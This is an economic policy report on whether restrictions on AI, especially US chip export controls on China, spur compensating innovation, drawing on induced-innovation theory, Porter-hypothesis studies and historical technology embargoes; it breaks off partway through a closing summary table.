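# Whether restrictions on AI spur compensating innovation that speeds global progress

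## The claim and the economic theory behind it

Governments that want to slow or steer the development of artificial intelligence can restrict developers' access to advanced chips or data, or their permission to run very large computations. An old objection is that people invent their way around such limits. If those inventions spread to unrestricted developers, a rule meant to slow one group could speed up everyone. The best-known version of the argument concerns US restrictions on chip sales to China.

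Developers train an AI model by running huge amounts of data through a network of adjustable numbers. This takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, which engineers count in operations (FLOP) or in chips. Most of it comes from accelerators, chips built for the calculations AI needs, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Huawei's Ascend. Developers can improve a model by using more compute or by finding a method that needs less of it. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. The frontier means the most capable AI systems in the world at a given time, and their developers.

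An export control forbids the sale of a product or technology to certain countries or buyers, or requires a license for it. Controls on accelerator chips reduce the compute available to the developers they target. If the shortage also pushes those developers to improve algorithmic efficiency sooner than they otherwise would have, other developers can copy what they learn, which they cannot do with a chip. Whether those improvements ever speed global progress more than the lost compute slows it is a separate question from which country leads, though the public argument is mostly about national leadership.

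### The dispute over chip controls

In August 2023, while US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China, the Chinese electronics company Huawei unveiled a smartphone with an advanced chip made in China. The following April, in CBS News' *Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on U.S. microchip production* (2024), Raimondo said the chip showed that "the export controls are working" because it was years behind American ones. The chip can also be read as evidence that the controls were not working. It was a 7-nanometre chip, generations ahead of the point where Washington had hoped to stop China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Raimondo Says Huawei’s Chip Breakthrough Is Years Behind US Tech* (2024). Both descriptions are accurate, but neither shows what Huawei would have built without the controls.

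Critics have argued for decades that export controls can backfire. In 1996 a US National Academies report on cryptography warned that they could "stimulate the growth of significant foreign competition". *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) quotes that warning alongside Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, who told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that "on net, American restrictions have accelerated China's innovation drive". In an interview reported in Bloomberg Law's *Arm CEO Sides With Nvidia Against US Export Limits on China* (2025), René Haas, the chief executive of the chip designer Arm, complained that controls "force other ecosystems to grow up", but he also said that they threaten to slow technological advance overall and make "the pie smaller".

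Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has argued this most forcefully. In December 2026 he told US lawmakers that a ban on all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry. IBTimes UK's *We Cannot Make the Same Mistake* reports that his prepared remarks also said a ban would give Huawei a protected home market in which to develop competing products before selling them abroad. Nvidia has a financial interest in the issue, since Huang puts the Chinese AI market at $50 billion. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that the sales themselves would boost China's chip industry, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). These statements alone do not show which prediction is right.

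People make a similar claim about rules unrelated to chips. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that well-designed AI safety regulation often speeds innovation, citing car-emission standards, which he says created Tesla and BYD. His argument is related to the Porter hypothesis, which holds that well-designed regulation prompts innovation and can even leave the regulated firms better off.

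### What scarcity does to invention

The claim draws on the theory of induced innovation, which goes back at least to John Hicks. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932) he wrote that a change in the relative prices of inputs to production is "itself a spur to invention, and to invention of a particular kind", the kind that economises on whatever has become expensive. In 1962 H. J. Habakkuk used the idea to explain why nineteenth-century American manufacturers, who faced scarcer and more expensive labour, adopted machinery faster than British ones. Robert Allen later made a similar case for eighteenth-century Britain, where high wages made the spinning jenny worth buying. The machine spread much more slowly in France and India, where wages were lower.

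In *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (2010), the economist Daron Acemoglu reviews these cases and finds the reasoning incomplete. Scarce, expensive labour makes labour-saving machines more attractive, but it also leaves fewer workers to operate them and less profit to pay for them. He notes that in most of the growth models economists use, scarce labour slows technological progress.

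*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) describes two forces that influence which technologies inventors work on, the price effect and the market size effect. The price effect draws inventors towards scarce inputs, because an improvement to an expensive input earns more per unit. The market size effect draws them towards abundant inputs, because an improvement pays off on every unit in use. In AI, a chip shortage makes each hour of computing more valuable, so a method that saves a tenth of each hour is worth more per hour, but the developer has fewer hours to save on.

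Which force is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. An elasticity of 0.5 means that when chips become 1% more expensive relative to other inputs, producers cut their use of chips relative to those inputs by only 0.5%. Economists call inputs complements when the elasticity is below one, since neither is much use without the other, and substitutes when it is above one.

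Acemoglu's lecture notes for MIT's *14.452 Economic Growth* add that, under fairly general conditions, when an input becomes more plentiful relative to the others, invention shifts in its favour. Conversely, a shortage of chips should always move research towards methods that rely less on chips. Developers can either get more out of each chip or improve substitutes for chips, such as data and researchers' time.

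### A worked example

Suppose that AI output depends equally on chips and on everything else, that a developer starts with 100 units of each, and that a control then cuts the chips to 50. The usual formula for this, one of the forms Acemoglu analyses, is

$$Y = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}C^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}R^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where Y is output, C is chips, R is the rest, and σ is the elasticity. When σ is 0.5 this simplifies to Y = 2 / (1/C + 1/R). With 100 of each, output is 100. With 50 chips it is 2 / (1/50 + 1/100), or 66.7. Now let someone invent a method that gets 10% more out of every chip, so that 50 chips do the work of 55. Output rises to 71.0, a gain of 4.3 units, or 6.5%. Before the cut the same method would have raised output from 100 to 104.8.

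The table repeats the calculation for other elasticities. Its last column shows how much a 10% improvement in everything except chips is worth after the cut.

| Elasticity | Output after the cut | 10% chip-efficiency gain, before the cut | Same gain, after the cut | As a share of output after the cut | 10% gain in other inputs, after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60.6 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 8.7% | 0.6 |
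| 0.5 | 66.7 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 6.5% | 2.1 |
| 1 | 70.7 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 4.9% | 3.5 |
| 2 | 72.9 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 4.1% | 4.2 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the control raises the value of a chip-saving method from 4.8% of output to 6.5%, twice the value of an equal improvement in the other inputs. A developer with a fixed research staff would therefore move people onto chip-saving work. But the control also reduces output, so the method's value in units of output falls from 4.8 to 4.3. A developer deciding how much research to fund has slightly less reason to fund this work than before, so the control changes the direction of research without increasing the amount.

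With an elasticity of 2, the result is the opposite of what the critics predict. The value of the chip-saving method falls from 4.9% of output to 4.1%, and from 4.9 units to 3.0, while improving the other inputs is worth more. A chip control would then steer research away from algorithmic efficiency and towards substitutes for computing.

For scarcity to raise the reward in units too, chips must be very hard to replace, as they are at an elasticity of 0.25. Acemoglu gives the exact condition for a technology that stretches the scarce input, assuming that doubling all inputs doubles output. Total spending on the scarce input, divided by spending on the rest, must be below (1 − σ)/σ. At an elasticity of 0.5 the threshold is 1, and the example starts at that ratio, so any cut in chips lowers the reward. At 0.25 the threshold is 3, and the reward grows until chips have fallen to roughly two-thirds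 of their old number. Further cuts shrink it, so a mild shortage can encourage more innovation than a severe one.

In every row, the 10% gain recovers only a small part of the output lost to the cut. Output returns to 100 only if each chip does twice as much work as before. The true elasticity for AI research has to be estimated from data, and the estimates are most relevant to proposals to cap computing power for every developer.

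Acemoglu also gives a reason to doubt that shortages produce a net gain. If markets are fully competitive and no firm's choices spill over to others, firms already use the technology that gives the most net output from the inputs they have. A small shortage may make them switch, but the switch is not an advance, because the new technology would have been no better than the old one at the old input levels. Under these assumptions, British firms in the nineteenth century would have bought American machines too if the machines had raised their net output.

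The conclusion changes when firms learn from one another's technology, or when a seller with market power develops the technology. In either case the economy starts with too little technology, and a push towards more of it can raise net output. AI plausibly meets both conditions, since developers learn from one another's publications and released models, and a few large companies do much of the work. In theory, then, a restriction can speed progress, but only where developers had left worthwhile improvements undiscovered. Acemoglu adds that total output can fall even then, because less of the scarce input is used.

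### Five links between a restriction and faster progress

Unlike the restriction in the worked example, chip controls bind only some developers, which helps the critics' case. Suppose a developer with 50 chips finds the 10% method, at an elasticity of 0.5, and publishes it. That developer gains 4.3 units, while a rival that still has 100 chips gains 4.8 and has lost nothing to the controls. A restriction on one group could push the frontier forward in this way, but only if five things are true.

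1. The restriction binds. The people it targets end up with less of the input than they would otherwise have had, after any stockpiling, smuggling or purchases elsewhere.
2. It redirects effort. They put money and people into saving the input or replacing it, and do not simply make do with less.
3. The result is additional, meaning that the innovation would not have happened, or not as soon, without the restriction.
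4. The innovation spreads to the frontier, and the developers there can use it.
5. The gain exceeds the loss, counting what the restricted developers would have contributed with full access to the input.

Recent events complicate the question of whether the restriction binds. The Trump administration has approved exports of Nvidia's H200, a powerful accelerator though not the company's best. The Korea Times reports that in August 2026 Nvidia told regulators the Chinese government had restricted sales of some H200 products to customers in China, so Beijing is responsible for at least part of any resulting shortage.

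China was already investing in chip self-sufficiency before the US controls, which weakens the case that the controls led to additional innovation. Milton Mueller's *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* blames the controls for building the rival that Washington fears, but it also describes a Chinese government that was already spending billions on self-sufficiency and discouraging its companies from buying Nvidia chips. Defence24's commentary *Why have US chip export controls failed?* argues at length that the controls backfired, but it dates the start of Washington's campaign to 2018 and China's first national chip fund, worth $22 billion, to 2014. It concedes that a competitive Chinese AI industry "would likely have developed anyway", which undermines most of its argument unless the controls sped up that development considerably.

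A case can have the first three links in place and still fail to advance the frontier, most commonly because the innovation is new only to the people who made it. Even if US controls caused Huawei to put a 7-nanometre chip in a phone, designers of the best American chips can learn little from one that is years behind theirs. The invention may also solve a problem that only restricted developers have. For example, a method of compensating for slow connections between chips is of limited use to developers who can buy chips with fast connections. The inventors may also keep their method to themselves, or the frontier laboratories may have already found it without publishing it.

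Even when an innovation spurred by a restriction reaches the frontier, the restriction also prevents other discoveries, because developers who are short of compute run fewer experiments. Nobody can observe the prevented discoveries, while methods developed under the shortage get papers and headlines, so the visible record probably makes restrictions look better for progress than they are.

The rest of this report applies these five questions to each case. It starts with environmental regulation because, as Abiri notes, much of the research on how regulation affects innovation deals with it.

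## Environmental rules and the Porter hypothesis

Until the early 1990s, almost all economists assumed that making a firm pollute less would cost it money. They reasoned that cleaning up takes workers and equipment that could have made something to sell, and that if a cleaner process were also cheaper, the firm would already be using it. Michael Porter, a business professor at Harvard, disputed this in a 1991 essay in *Scientific American*. He and Claas van der Linde expanded the argument in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (1995), arguing that strict but well-designed rules prompt inventions that recover part of the cost of compliance, and sometimes more than the full cost.

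### How a rule could pay for itself

The argument depends on firms overlooking profitable opportunities. Many economists doubt this, reasoning that someone would already have taken them. Porter and van der Linde replied that managers miss many such opportunities because they have limited attention and incomplete information. One of their examples was Green Lights, a voluntary programme in which the US Environmental Protection Agency advised firms on saving electricity. Nearly 80% of the reported lighting upgrades paid for themselves within two years, yet the firms had not made them before joining. This is good evidence that firms miss savings, but the agency helped firms find them through advice, without forcing them to act.

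A rule can expose such savings because pollution is often material that a firm has bought and then thrown away, and few firms keep track of it. One large chemical producer believed it had 40 waste streams until an audit found 497. When regulations made Dow Chemical close some of its wastewater ponds, the company redesigned the process for $250,000 and saved $2.4 million a year. Raytheon, an electronics manufacturer, had to stop cleaning its circuit boards with ozone-destroying chemicals. Its scientists at first thought this impossible, but the replacement cost less to run and improved the average quality of the boards.

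A firm that knows a standard is coming can invest in meeting it without worrying that the investment will be wasted or that a rival will gain ground by ignoring the problem. Firms in the first country to regulate may also win an export market. Scandinavian paper mills adopted cleaner processes early, and their suppliers went on to sell bleaching equipment abroad.

Porter and van der Linde attached conditions to their hypothesis. A rule should set a goal, leave the method to industry and stay in place long enough for firms to plan around it. It should also be strict, since firms can meet a lax rule by fitting a filter at the end of the pipe, while a strict one makes them rethink the process. The export advantage appears only if other countries later want the same thing.

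Their broadest evidence came from INFORM, an environmental research organisation, which examined 181 waste-reducing changes at 29 American chemical plants and found only one that raised net costs. But the plants cited waste disposal costs more often than regulation as their motive, so some of these changes would probably have happened without new rules.

### The critics' reply

Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995), economists at Resources for the Future, a Washington think tank, answered in the same issue of the journal with *Tightening Environmental Standards*. They argued that savings of this kind are special cases, and tiny next to the cost of pollution control. In the standard theory of the firm, companies make profitable changes without being required to. They also pointed out that with hundreds of thousands of regulated firms in the United States, a few will always come out ahead, so a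 list of successes is weak evidence. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, officials at Dow and three other companies that Porter and van der Linde had cited said environmental protection was still a significant net cost. Nationally, pollution control cost $102 billion in 1992, while the estimated savings were less than $2 billion.

Porter and van der Linde argued that figures like these can overstate the net cost of regulation. Firms can easily report the price of a filter, but the savings from a redesigned process are harder to identify, and forecasts of compliance costs tend to be too high. Analysts had expected early permits to emit a ton of sulphur dioxide to cost $300 to $600, but they traded at $170 to $250. These are fair points, but firms still bear a cost when compliance costs half as much as forecast. The savings in the 1992 figures would have to be more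 than fifty times larger to offset the costs.

*The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) collects several explanations from later theorists for why a firm might need a push towards something profitable. Managers may put off investments that cost money now and pay off later. They may exaggerate the cost of a new technology to their own superiors. Or each firm may hold back because its competitors will copy whatever it invents, and a rule that makes all of them invest can then leave all of them better off. Copying among competitors is the explanation most relevant to AI, and is also one of the conditions under which Acemoglu found that scarcity can raise net output.

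Ambec and colleagues also cite a contrary result from the economist Joshua Gans. He showed that a tighter cap on emissions reduces fossil fuel use, which in turn reduces the reward for using fossil fuel more efficiently, an example of Acemoglu's market size effect.

### Three versions of the hypothesis

Critics and supporters of the Porter hypothesis were sometimes arguing about different claims. Jaffe and Palmer (1997), in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation*, distinguished three versions of the hypothesis, and most later studies use their labels.

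- The weak form holds that regulation prompts firms to innovate in certain ways, typically to meet the rule at lower cost.
- The narrow form holds that certain types of regulation prompt innovation, namely those that set an outcome and leave firms to decide how to reach it.
- The strong form holds that the shock of a new rule leads firms to innovations that both satisfy the rule and raise their profits.

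The weak form is compatible with the critics' argument that a firm already maximizing its profit cannot earn more under an extra constraint. If the firm was already maximizing profit, the added innovation costs it more than it gains, not counting the value of cleaner air to everyone else.

Applied to AI, the weak form covers little more than redirected effort. The strong form comes closer to a net gain, but it concerns the profits of regulated firms or a country's competitiveness. A firm can raise its profits by taking customers from a foreign rival without advancing the world's technology.

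### What happened to research

Jaffe and Palmer looked for the effect in 24 groups of US manufacturing industries between 1975 and 1991. They used each group's spending on pollution-control equipment to measure the burden of regulation, and compared each group with its own past. A 10% rise in that spending was associated with about 1.5% more company-funded research and development (R&D) the following year. The number of successful patent applications did not change detectably. Compliance spending is an imperfect measure of how strict the rules are, since an industry can also spend a lot by responding inefficiently to a mild rule.

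The patent count covered all inventions. An earlier study by Jean Lanjouw and Ashoka Mody, which Jaffe and Palmer discuss, counted only environmental patents and found that they rose one to two years after compliance costs did. So environmental patents may have increased while patents in other fields fell, or the increase may have been too small to show up in the total. It is hard to tell which, because the two studies used different data.

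Energy prices allow a test that does not rely on compliance spending. In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002), David Popp compared US patents for energy technologies with energy prices from 1970 to 1994. A 10% higher price eventually raised these patents' share of all US patents by about 3.5%, and more than half of the effect came within five years. Popp also found that inventors produced more when they had better earlier knowledge to build on. Because he measured a share, his result shows that higher prices shifted invention toward energy technologies, but not that they increased the total amount of invention.

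### Whether it displaced other research

If a rule only moves researchers from one problem to another, it speeds progress on the second by slowing progress on the first. Jaffe and Palmer found more total R&D in the regulated industries, so those industries did not just move money around within a fixed budget. But the supply of researchers is nearly fixed in the short run, so the additional researchers may have come from other industries. Jaffe and Palmer could not tell whether the added research was an expensive diversion or a sign that firms had started to think more creatively.

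Since 2005, the European Union's carbon market has capped emissions from large industrial sites and let companies trade permits. Sites below a size threshold are exempt, so economists can compare regulated companies with very similar unregulated ones. In *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (2016), Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre used a difference-in-differences design, which compared how patenting changed over time in the two groups. The regulated companies filed up to 10% more low-carbon patents than they otherwise would have, and they did not file fewer patents in other fields. But these companies accounted for only a small part of European low-carbon patenting, so the carbon market raised the total by less than 1%.

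*Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016), by Philippe Aghion, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, found clear displacement in the car industry. It compared firms that faced different fuel prices because they were active in different national markets. A 10% higher fuel price was associated with roughly 10% more patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles and roughly 6% fewer for combustion engines. Firms also tended to keep inventing in fields they already knew, so a temporary push can have lasting effects. Abiri's claim that emission standards created Tesla and BYD is consistent with these findings, though the paper studied fuel prices, not standards.

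Less research on combustion engines is a success for climate policy, but it counts as a loss when judging whether a restriction speeds up technology in general. Patent counts alone do not measure whether the new work was worth more than the work it replaced. Porter and van der Linde expected that it often would be, arguing that firms had neglected environmental improvements for so long that the returns there were still high. AI developers had no comparable reason to neglect algorithmic efficiency before the chip controls, since saving compute has always saved them money.

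### What the reviews report

The literature has grown since the 1990s, and four reviews compare results from different parts of it. *The impact of environmental regulation on innovation and international competitiveness*, a 2024 working paper, summarises earlier studies. Cohen and Tubb (2018), in *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness*, pooled more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications on productivity and competitiveness. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* combined 58 papers on green innovation. Lah and Kotnik (2025), in *Empirical evaluation of the Porter hypothesis*, tallied the conclusions of the 84 most cited papers from 2016 to 2022. A dash in the table means the review's main results do not address that form.

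| Review | Weak form | Narrow form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The impact of environmental regulation on innovation and international competitiveness* | Several studies support it | Several studies support it | Conflicting results |
| Cohen and Tubb | – | – | Most often no significant effect; a positive one is likelier for countries and regions than for firms |
| *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* | Supported | Supported | – |
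| Lah and Kotnik | The form most often confirmed | Rejected much more often | Rejected much more often |

The reviews consistently support the weak form of the Porter hypothesis but not the strong form, and they disagree about the narrow form. Counting how many studies support each form is crude because it gives small and large studies the same weight. Support for the weak form also doesn't show that total innovation increased, since green patents can rise while other patents fall.

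Cohen and Tubb consider their findings consistent with the strong form, arguing that strict but flexible rules may raise a country's competitiveness over time. This reading is generous, since the typical estimate shows no significant effect. But a country can gain even if its regulated firms do not. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, notes that rules may drive out firms that cannot cope and let in new ones with better technology, though it calls the evidence so far inconclusive.

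Mansouri and Tounsi (2026), in *Market-based environmental regulation and competitiveness*, studied environmental taxes in 48 countries from 1995 to 2021. They found that the taxes raised R&D and productivity in developed economies but had little effect in developing ones. To separate the effect of taxes from other influences, they relied on each country's past carbon emissions. Past emissions plausibly affect productivity in other ways too, for instance through a country's mix of industries, so the estimates deserve some caution.

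### When the rule denies an input

An environmental rule applies to every firm in a country, and firms can usually find another way to make their product, whereas an export control applies only to foreign buyers, as China's cuts in rare-earth exports did in 2010. Like the rules that Porter and van der Linde recommended, a chip control can be strict without telling Chinese developers how to respond. But unrestricted developers may have no use for the resulting innovations.

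Porter and van der Linde saw this problem in environmental regulation. The US Superfund law created expertise in cleaning up abandoned hazardous waste sites, which does little for American exporters if no other country requires the same clean-up. Similarly, a Chinese-made substitute for an Nvidia chip has little export value as long as foreign customers can buy something better. A training method that needs less compute is more useful abroad, because developers with plenty of chips want to save compute too.

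Firms under export controls also have different expectations from firms under environmental rules. An environmental regulator wants firms to find a cheap way to comply, while a government that imposes an export control may tighten it if firms find a workaround. Jaffe and Palmer mention a similar worry about pollution rules, that firms may hesitate to innovate if success will bring stricter standards. The threat of further cuts in chip supply could instead encourage Chinese suppliers to innovate, since it gives Chinese customers a reason to buy from them even when their chips are worse.

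The largest difference between environmental rules and chip controls is that chip controls restrict research itself. A dye factory that must clean up its wastewater keeps its laboratory, and can hire more chemists if the problem is worth solving. AI researchers test new methods by training models, so their experiments need the same chips that the control restricts. The industries in Jaffe and Palmer's data faced no such limit when they raised their R&D, so their response is a poor guide to what AI developers could do.

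Pollution rules put fairly light pressure on most firms. Porter and van der Linde estimated that pollution control made up about 3% of capital spending outside a few heavily polluting sectors, and took this as a reason to doubt that it crowded out much else. Compute, by contrast, is among the largest costs of training an advanced AI model, so a shortage of it is likely to draw far more effort than a wastewater rule and to displace more of the developer's other research.

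## Technology embargoes before AI, from Napoleon's blockade to the 2015 supercomputer chip ban

An embargo is a government's ban on trade in some or all goods with a particular country. Past technology embargoes resemble chip controls more closely than pollution rules do, and they are old enough that their results are known. In five episodes between 1806 and 2016, the countries affected ended up anywhere from decades behind the leaders to briefly ahead of them.

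### Napoleon's blockade and French cotton

In the second half of the eighteenth century, British inventors built machines that spun many cotton threads at once. Britain banned the export of these machines and the emigration of skilled workers until 1843. France obtained blueprints anyway, sent industrial spies and paid the wages of at least 100 foreign workers. Yet in 1790 France had only about 900 spinning jennies, an early type of these machines, while Britain had about 18,000. The French lacked the skill, which economists call tacit knowledge, that comes from running and repairing the machines.

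In 1806, during his war with Britain, Napoleon closed the ports of continental Europe to British goods. He wanted to damage the British economy and had no plan to help French cotton mills, an industry he disliked because it depended on imported raw cotton. British yarn became harder to get, so the effect on French weavers was much like that of a foreign embargo, even though France had imposed the restriction itself.

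The blockade leaked more in the south than in the north. French troops held much of the North Sea coast, while the British navy dominated the Mediterranean, and an uprising in Spain opened a land route into France from 1808. Juhász (2015), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, used this unevenness to measure how protection affected French spinning. She used ship movements reported in a shipping newspaper to calculate how much longer the route from London to each French department, or administrative district, had become. The average route grew from the equivalent of 379 kilometres over land to 1,055. She then compared 88 departments before and after the blockade, using a version of the difference-in-differences design that Calel and Dechezleprêtre applied to the European carbon market.

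Departments whose trade routes to Britain lengthened more during the blockade added more cotton-spinning capacity. A department at the 75th percentile of the increase in route length is predicted to have added more capacity than one at the 25th, by an amount about equal to the average capacity in 1812. Across the empire, the number of spindles, which twist the thread, rose from about 380,000 in 1803 to about 1.4 million in 1812. Wool and leather, which France traded less with Britain, showed no such pattern, so a general wartime boom in the north is an unlikely explanation. Along the Spanish border, where British yarn kept arriving, modern mills went bankrupt.

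The effect lasted long after the war. Each extra spindle in 1812 led to two or three more in 1840 and five or six more in 1887. France went from a net importer to a net exporter of cotton goods. As late as 1850, France and Belgium, which had both been part of Napoleon's empire, still had more cotton spinning than other continental countries, which suggests that the industry would not have grown so early without protection. Of the five cases, this one has the best evidence that a restriction led to something that would not have happened otherwise.

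But the additional activity was mostly wider use of a British invention. Better-protected departments did not switch to newer types of machine any faster than others. After the war France kept British textiles out until 1860, and *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument* (Pseudoerasmus, 2016), a post on a pseudonymous economic history blog, argues that this long protection may have kept the industry backward. It quotes the historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that French spinners in the late 1850s produced about 40% as much per worker as British ones, roughly the British level of 1830. The published version of Juhász's paper (2018) reported that the protected regions had higher industrial output per person up to the second half of the century, but not later.

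The blockade years did produce one invention that spread abroad. In 1810 Napoleon offered a million francs for a machine to spin flax, which France could grow itself. The engineer Philippe de Girard patented one that year, and British linen mills later adopted his method of spinning the fibre wet. As Acemoglu's theory allows, a shortage of cotton had steered invention towards a substitute.

### CoCom and the Soviet copies of IBM

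In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. Its members, which came to include Japan and most of NATO, agreed on lists of goods to withhold, such as computers, telecommunications equipment and machine tools. CoCom lasted until 1994.

The CoCom controls leaked badly. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of CoCom's lessons for controls on China, describes about a thousand Soviet intelligence agents working to steal foreign technology by the early 1980s. In the 1970s, CoCom members requested thousands of exceptions a year for their own exporters. The US Defense Department calculated that Soviet acquisitions cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. The department wanted tighter controls, which gave it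 a reason to stress the leaks, but other evidence also points to large-scale evasion.

In the late 1950s, Soviet computer designers were serious rivals to Western ones. On 30 December 1967 the Soviet leadership adopted a plan that relied on foreign technology and drew resources away from domestic designs. The new family of computers, called Ryad, was modeled on IBM's System/360, a highly successful range of machines that could all run the same programs.

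The embargo did not obviously cause this decision, which came within months of the United States relaxing its controls on computer production lines for Eastern Europe (Cappiello, *Minding the Gap*, 2010). IBM had already sold older models to Bulgaria, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and Soviet planners had reason to expect more access. On this account, the looser embargo weakened the case for domestic invention, and tighter controls might have kept Soviet designers working on their own machines. But *How IBM Won* (Bodrova and Kalinov, 2025) uses declassified Soviet archives to show that in 1967 the leadership accepted that its earlier efforts had failed and that the gap was still growing. The leadership also ignored other options that leading scientists proposed.

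Copying a proven IBM design removed much of the risk, and Soviet users hoped to run IBM's large library of software. But in 1967 Soviet factories did not yet mass-produce integrated circuits, the small chips on which this generation of computers depended. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973) judged the effort at least three years late and predicted an output of a few hundred machines in 1975, when planners had apparently hoped for 3,000 to 5,000 a year. The report also noted that having an IBM computer to inspect probably helped engineers build a prototype but did not make it any easier to move from the laboratory to mass production, a difficulty that French spinners with British blueprints had also faced.

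By the mid-1970s Ryad machines were about seven years behind Western ones, according to the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980). The agency expected the gap to widen, so that in the late 1980s the Soviet bloc would be using computers comparable to Western models of the early 1970s. The lag came partly from the strategy of copying, since engineers cannot copy a machine until it exists, and its makers move on while the copy is in development.

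Soviet managers also had little to gain from taking risks with new technology. *Hard Then, Harder Now* recounts how one group made British suppliers of chemical equipment expand the instruction "open valve A" to specify using both hands and turning the valve three times counterclockwise. According to the study, this inability to absorb and spread technology held the Soviet Union back more than the embargo did.

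Other countries gained almost nothing from Ryad. Several Eastern European countries that held licences for incompatible Western computers reluctantly joined the project. Soviet chips had pins 2.5 millimetres apart instead of the Western 2.54, so they did not fit Western equipment. East Germany's ES-1040 combined three features for speeding up instructions, which no single IBM model did, but each feature already existed in Western machines.

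### India's supercomputer and rocket engine

In the 1980s India tried to buy a Cray X-MP, one of the fastest supercomputers of the time. The United States sold India's weather service a smaller model than it had requested and refused to supply one to the Indian Institute of Science, fearing that researchers could use it for weapons work. In 1988 the Indian government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing and gave it three years to produce an alternative.

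The centre finished its PARAM 8000 on schedule in 1991. It connected many cheap processors and divided each problem among them, rather than trying to reproduce the Cray's custom-built ones. American and British companies were already selling machines that worked this way. The PARAM's processors came from Britain, so the refusal had blocked the purchase of a finished supercomputer but not of the parts to build one. A full-size PARAM reached a peak of about a billion calculations a second, while Intel's Touchstone Delta, which entered service the same year, sustained more than ten times as many. India exported a few machines, but other countries were moving to this kind of computing without its help.

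The rocket engine took much longer. A cryogenic engine burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen. It can lift heavier satellites with the same weight of fuel, but its pumps and seals must work at around −250°C. In 1991 India agreed to buy engines and the technology to make them from the Soviet Union. The United States argued that the deal violated an international agreement on missile technology, and imposed sanctions on both countries' space agencies in 1992. Russia then agreed to supply finished engines but not the technology to make them.

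India started its own engine programme in 1994. The engine failed on its first flight in 2010 and first helped put a satellite into orbit in January 2014, half a century after an American rocket had first flown with an engine of this type. India gained an independent launcher that it could also offer to foreign customers. Engine designers elsewhere learned little from the programme because the engine closely followed the Russian design.

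### European satellites without American parts

After a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed in 1996, a congressional inquiry concluded that US companies investigating launch failures had helped China improve its rockets. Congress responded by putting commercial satellites under weapons export rules from March 1999. European manufacturers that used American components then needed US permission to export their satellites, and in practice could not launch them on Chinese rockets.

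The French company that became Thales Alenia Space replaced the US-controlled components and advertised satellites free of them. China launched one, Chinasat 6B, in 2007. Europe already had a mature satellite industry, so the work was mainly finding, testing and approving other parts. The satellites were good enough to sell commercially, and operators gained a supplier whose sales Washington could not veto. But the new satellites had no technical advantage over the earlier ones, and the engineers who replaced the parts could have spent that time improving the satellites.

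Not all the parts had been replaced, either. In 2013 Aeroflex, an American components maker, settled a US government case over unlicensed exports, some of which had ended up in these satellites, and Thales Alenia dropped the product line. US manufacturers had complained for years about lost orders, and in 2014 the government moved most commercial satellites back to less restrictive rules.

### The Xeon refusal and Sunway TaihuLight

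China's Tianhe-2, which used Intel's Xeon processors, became the world's fastest supercomputer in June 2013. In February 2015 the US Commerce Department put four Chinese institutions connected with it on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that can receive controlled US goods only under licence. The department said the institutions were using supercomputers in nuclear weapons research, and it refused to let Intel supply chips for an upgrade.

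In June 2016 China unveiled Sunway TaihuLight, which used Chinese-designed processors. It performed 93 quadrillion operations a second on the standard ranking test, nearly three times as many as Tianhe-2. At first sight this is the critics' strongest case, because a target of the restriction had extended its lead within sixteen months of it.

But sixteen months is too short to design a new processor and build a supercomputer with about 41,000 of them. Chinese engineers had been developing this processor family for years, and had used an earlier version in the Sunway BlueLight supercomputer in 2011. The centre in Wuxi that housed TaihuLight was also not one of the four institutions on the list. The ban may have brought more money or urgency to the project, which was already under way.

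The clearer response to the ban was the Matrix-2000, an accelerator that China's National University of Defense Technology built to upgrade the Tianhe-2 supercomputer. The upgraded machine entered the world ranking in 2018, three years after the ban, at about half the speed of the top-ranked machine, which was American.

TaihuLight advanced the frontier of scientific computing. It held first place for two years, and Chinese teams used it for simulations of the atmosphere and earthquakes that won the field's main award, the Gordon Bell Prize, in 2016 and 2017. It was much weaker on problems that require moving a lot of data to and from memory, where it reached about 0.3% of its peak speed and ranked behind older machines. Foreign supercomputer centres did not adopt its processor. It also did not prompt the United States to build Summit, the machine that overtook it, because the US Department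 of Energy had already ordered Summit in November 2014.

| Episode | What the target lost | Response | Time taken | Distance from the world's best | Gain to other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French cotton | British yarn and cloth | More mills with known machines | About 9 years | 40% of British output per worker in the 1850s | Little from cotton; a flax-spinning method |
| Soviet computers | Western computers and chip-making equipment | Copies of IBM machines | About 5 years to first production | 7 years behind, and widening | Almost none |
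| Indian supercomputer | The Cray model it wanted | Many cheap processors linked together | 3 years | Less than a tenth of the top speed | A few exports |
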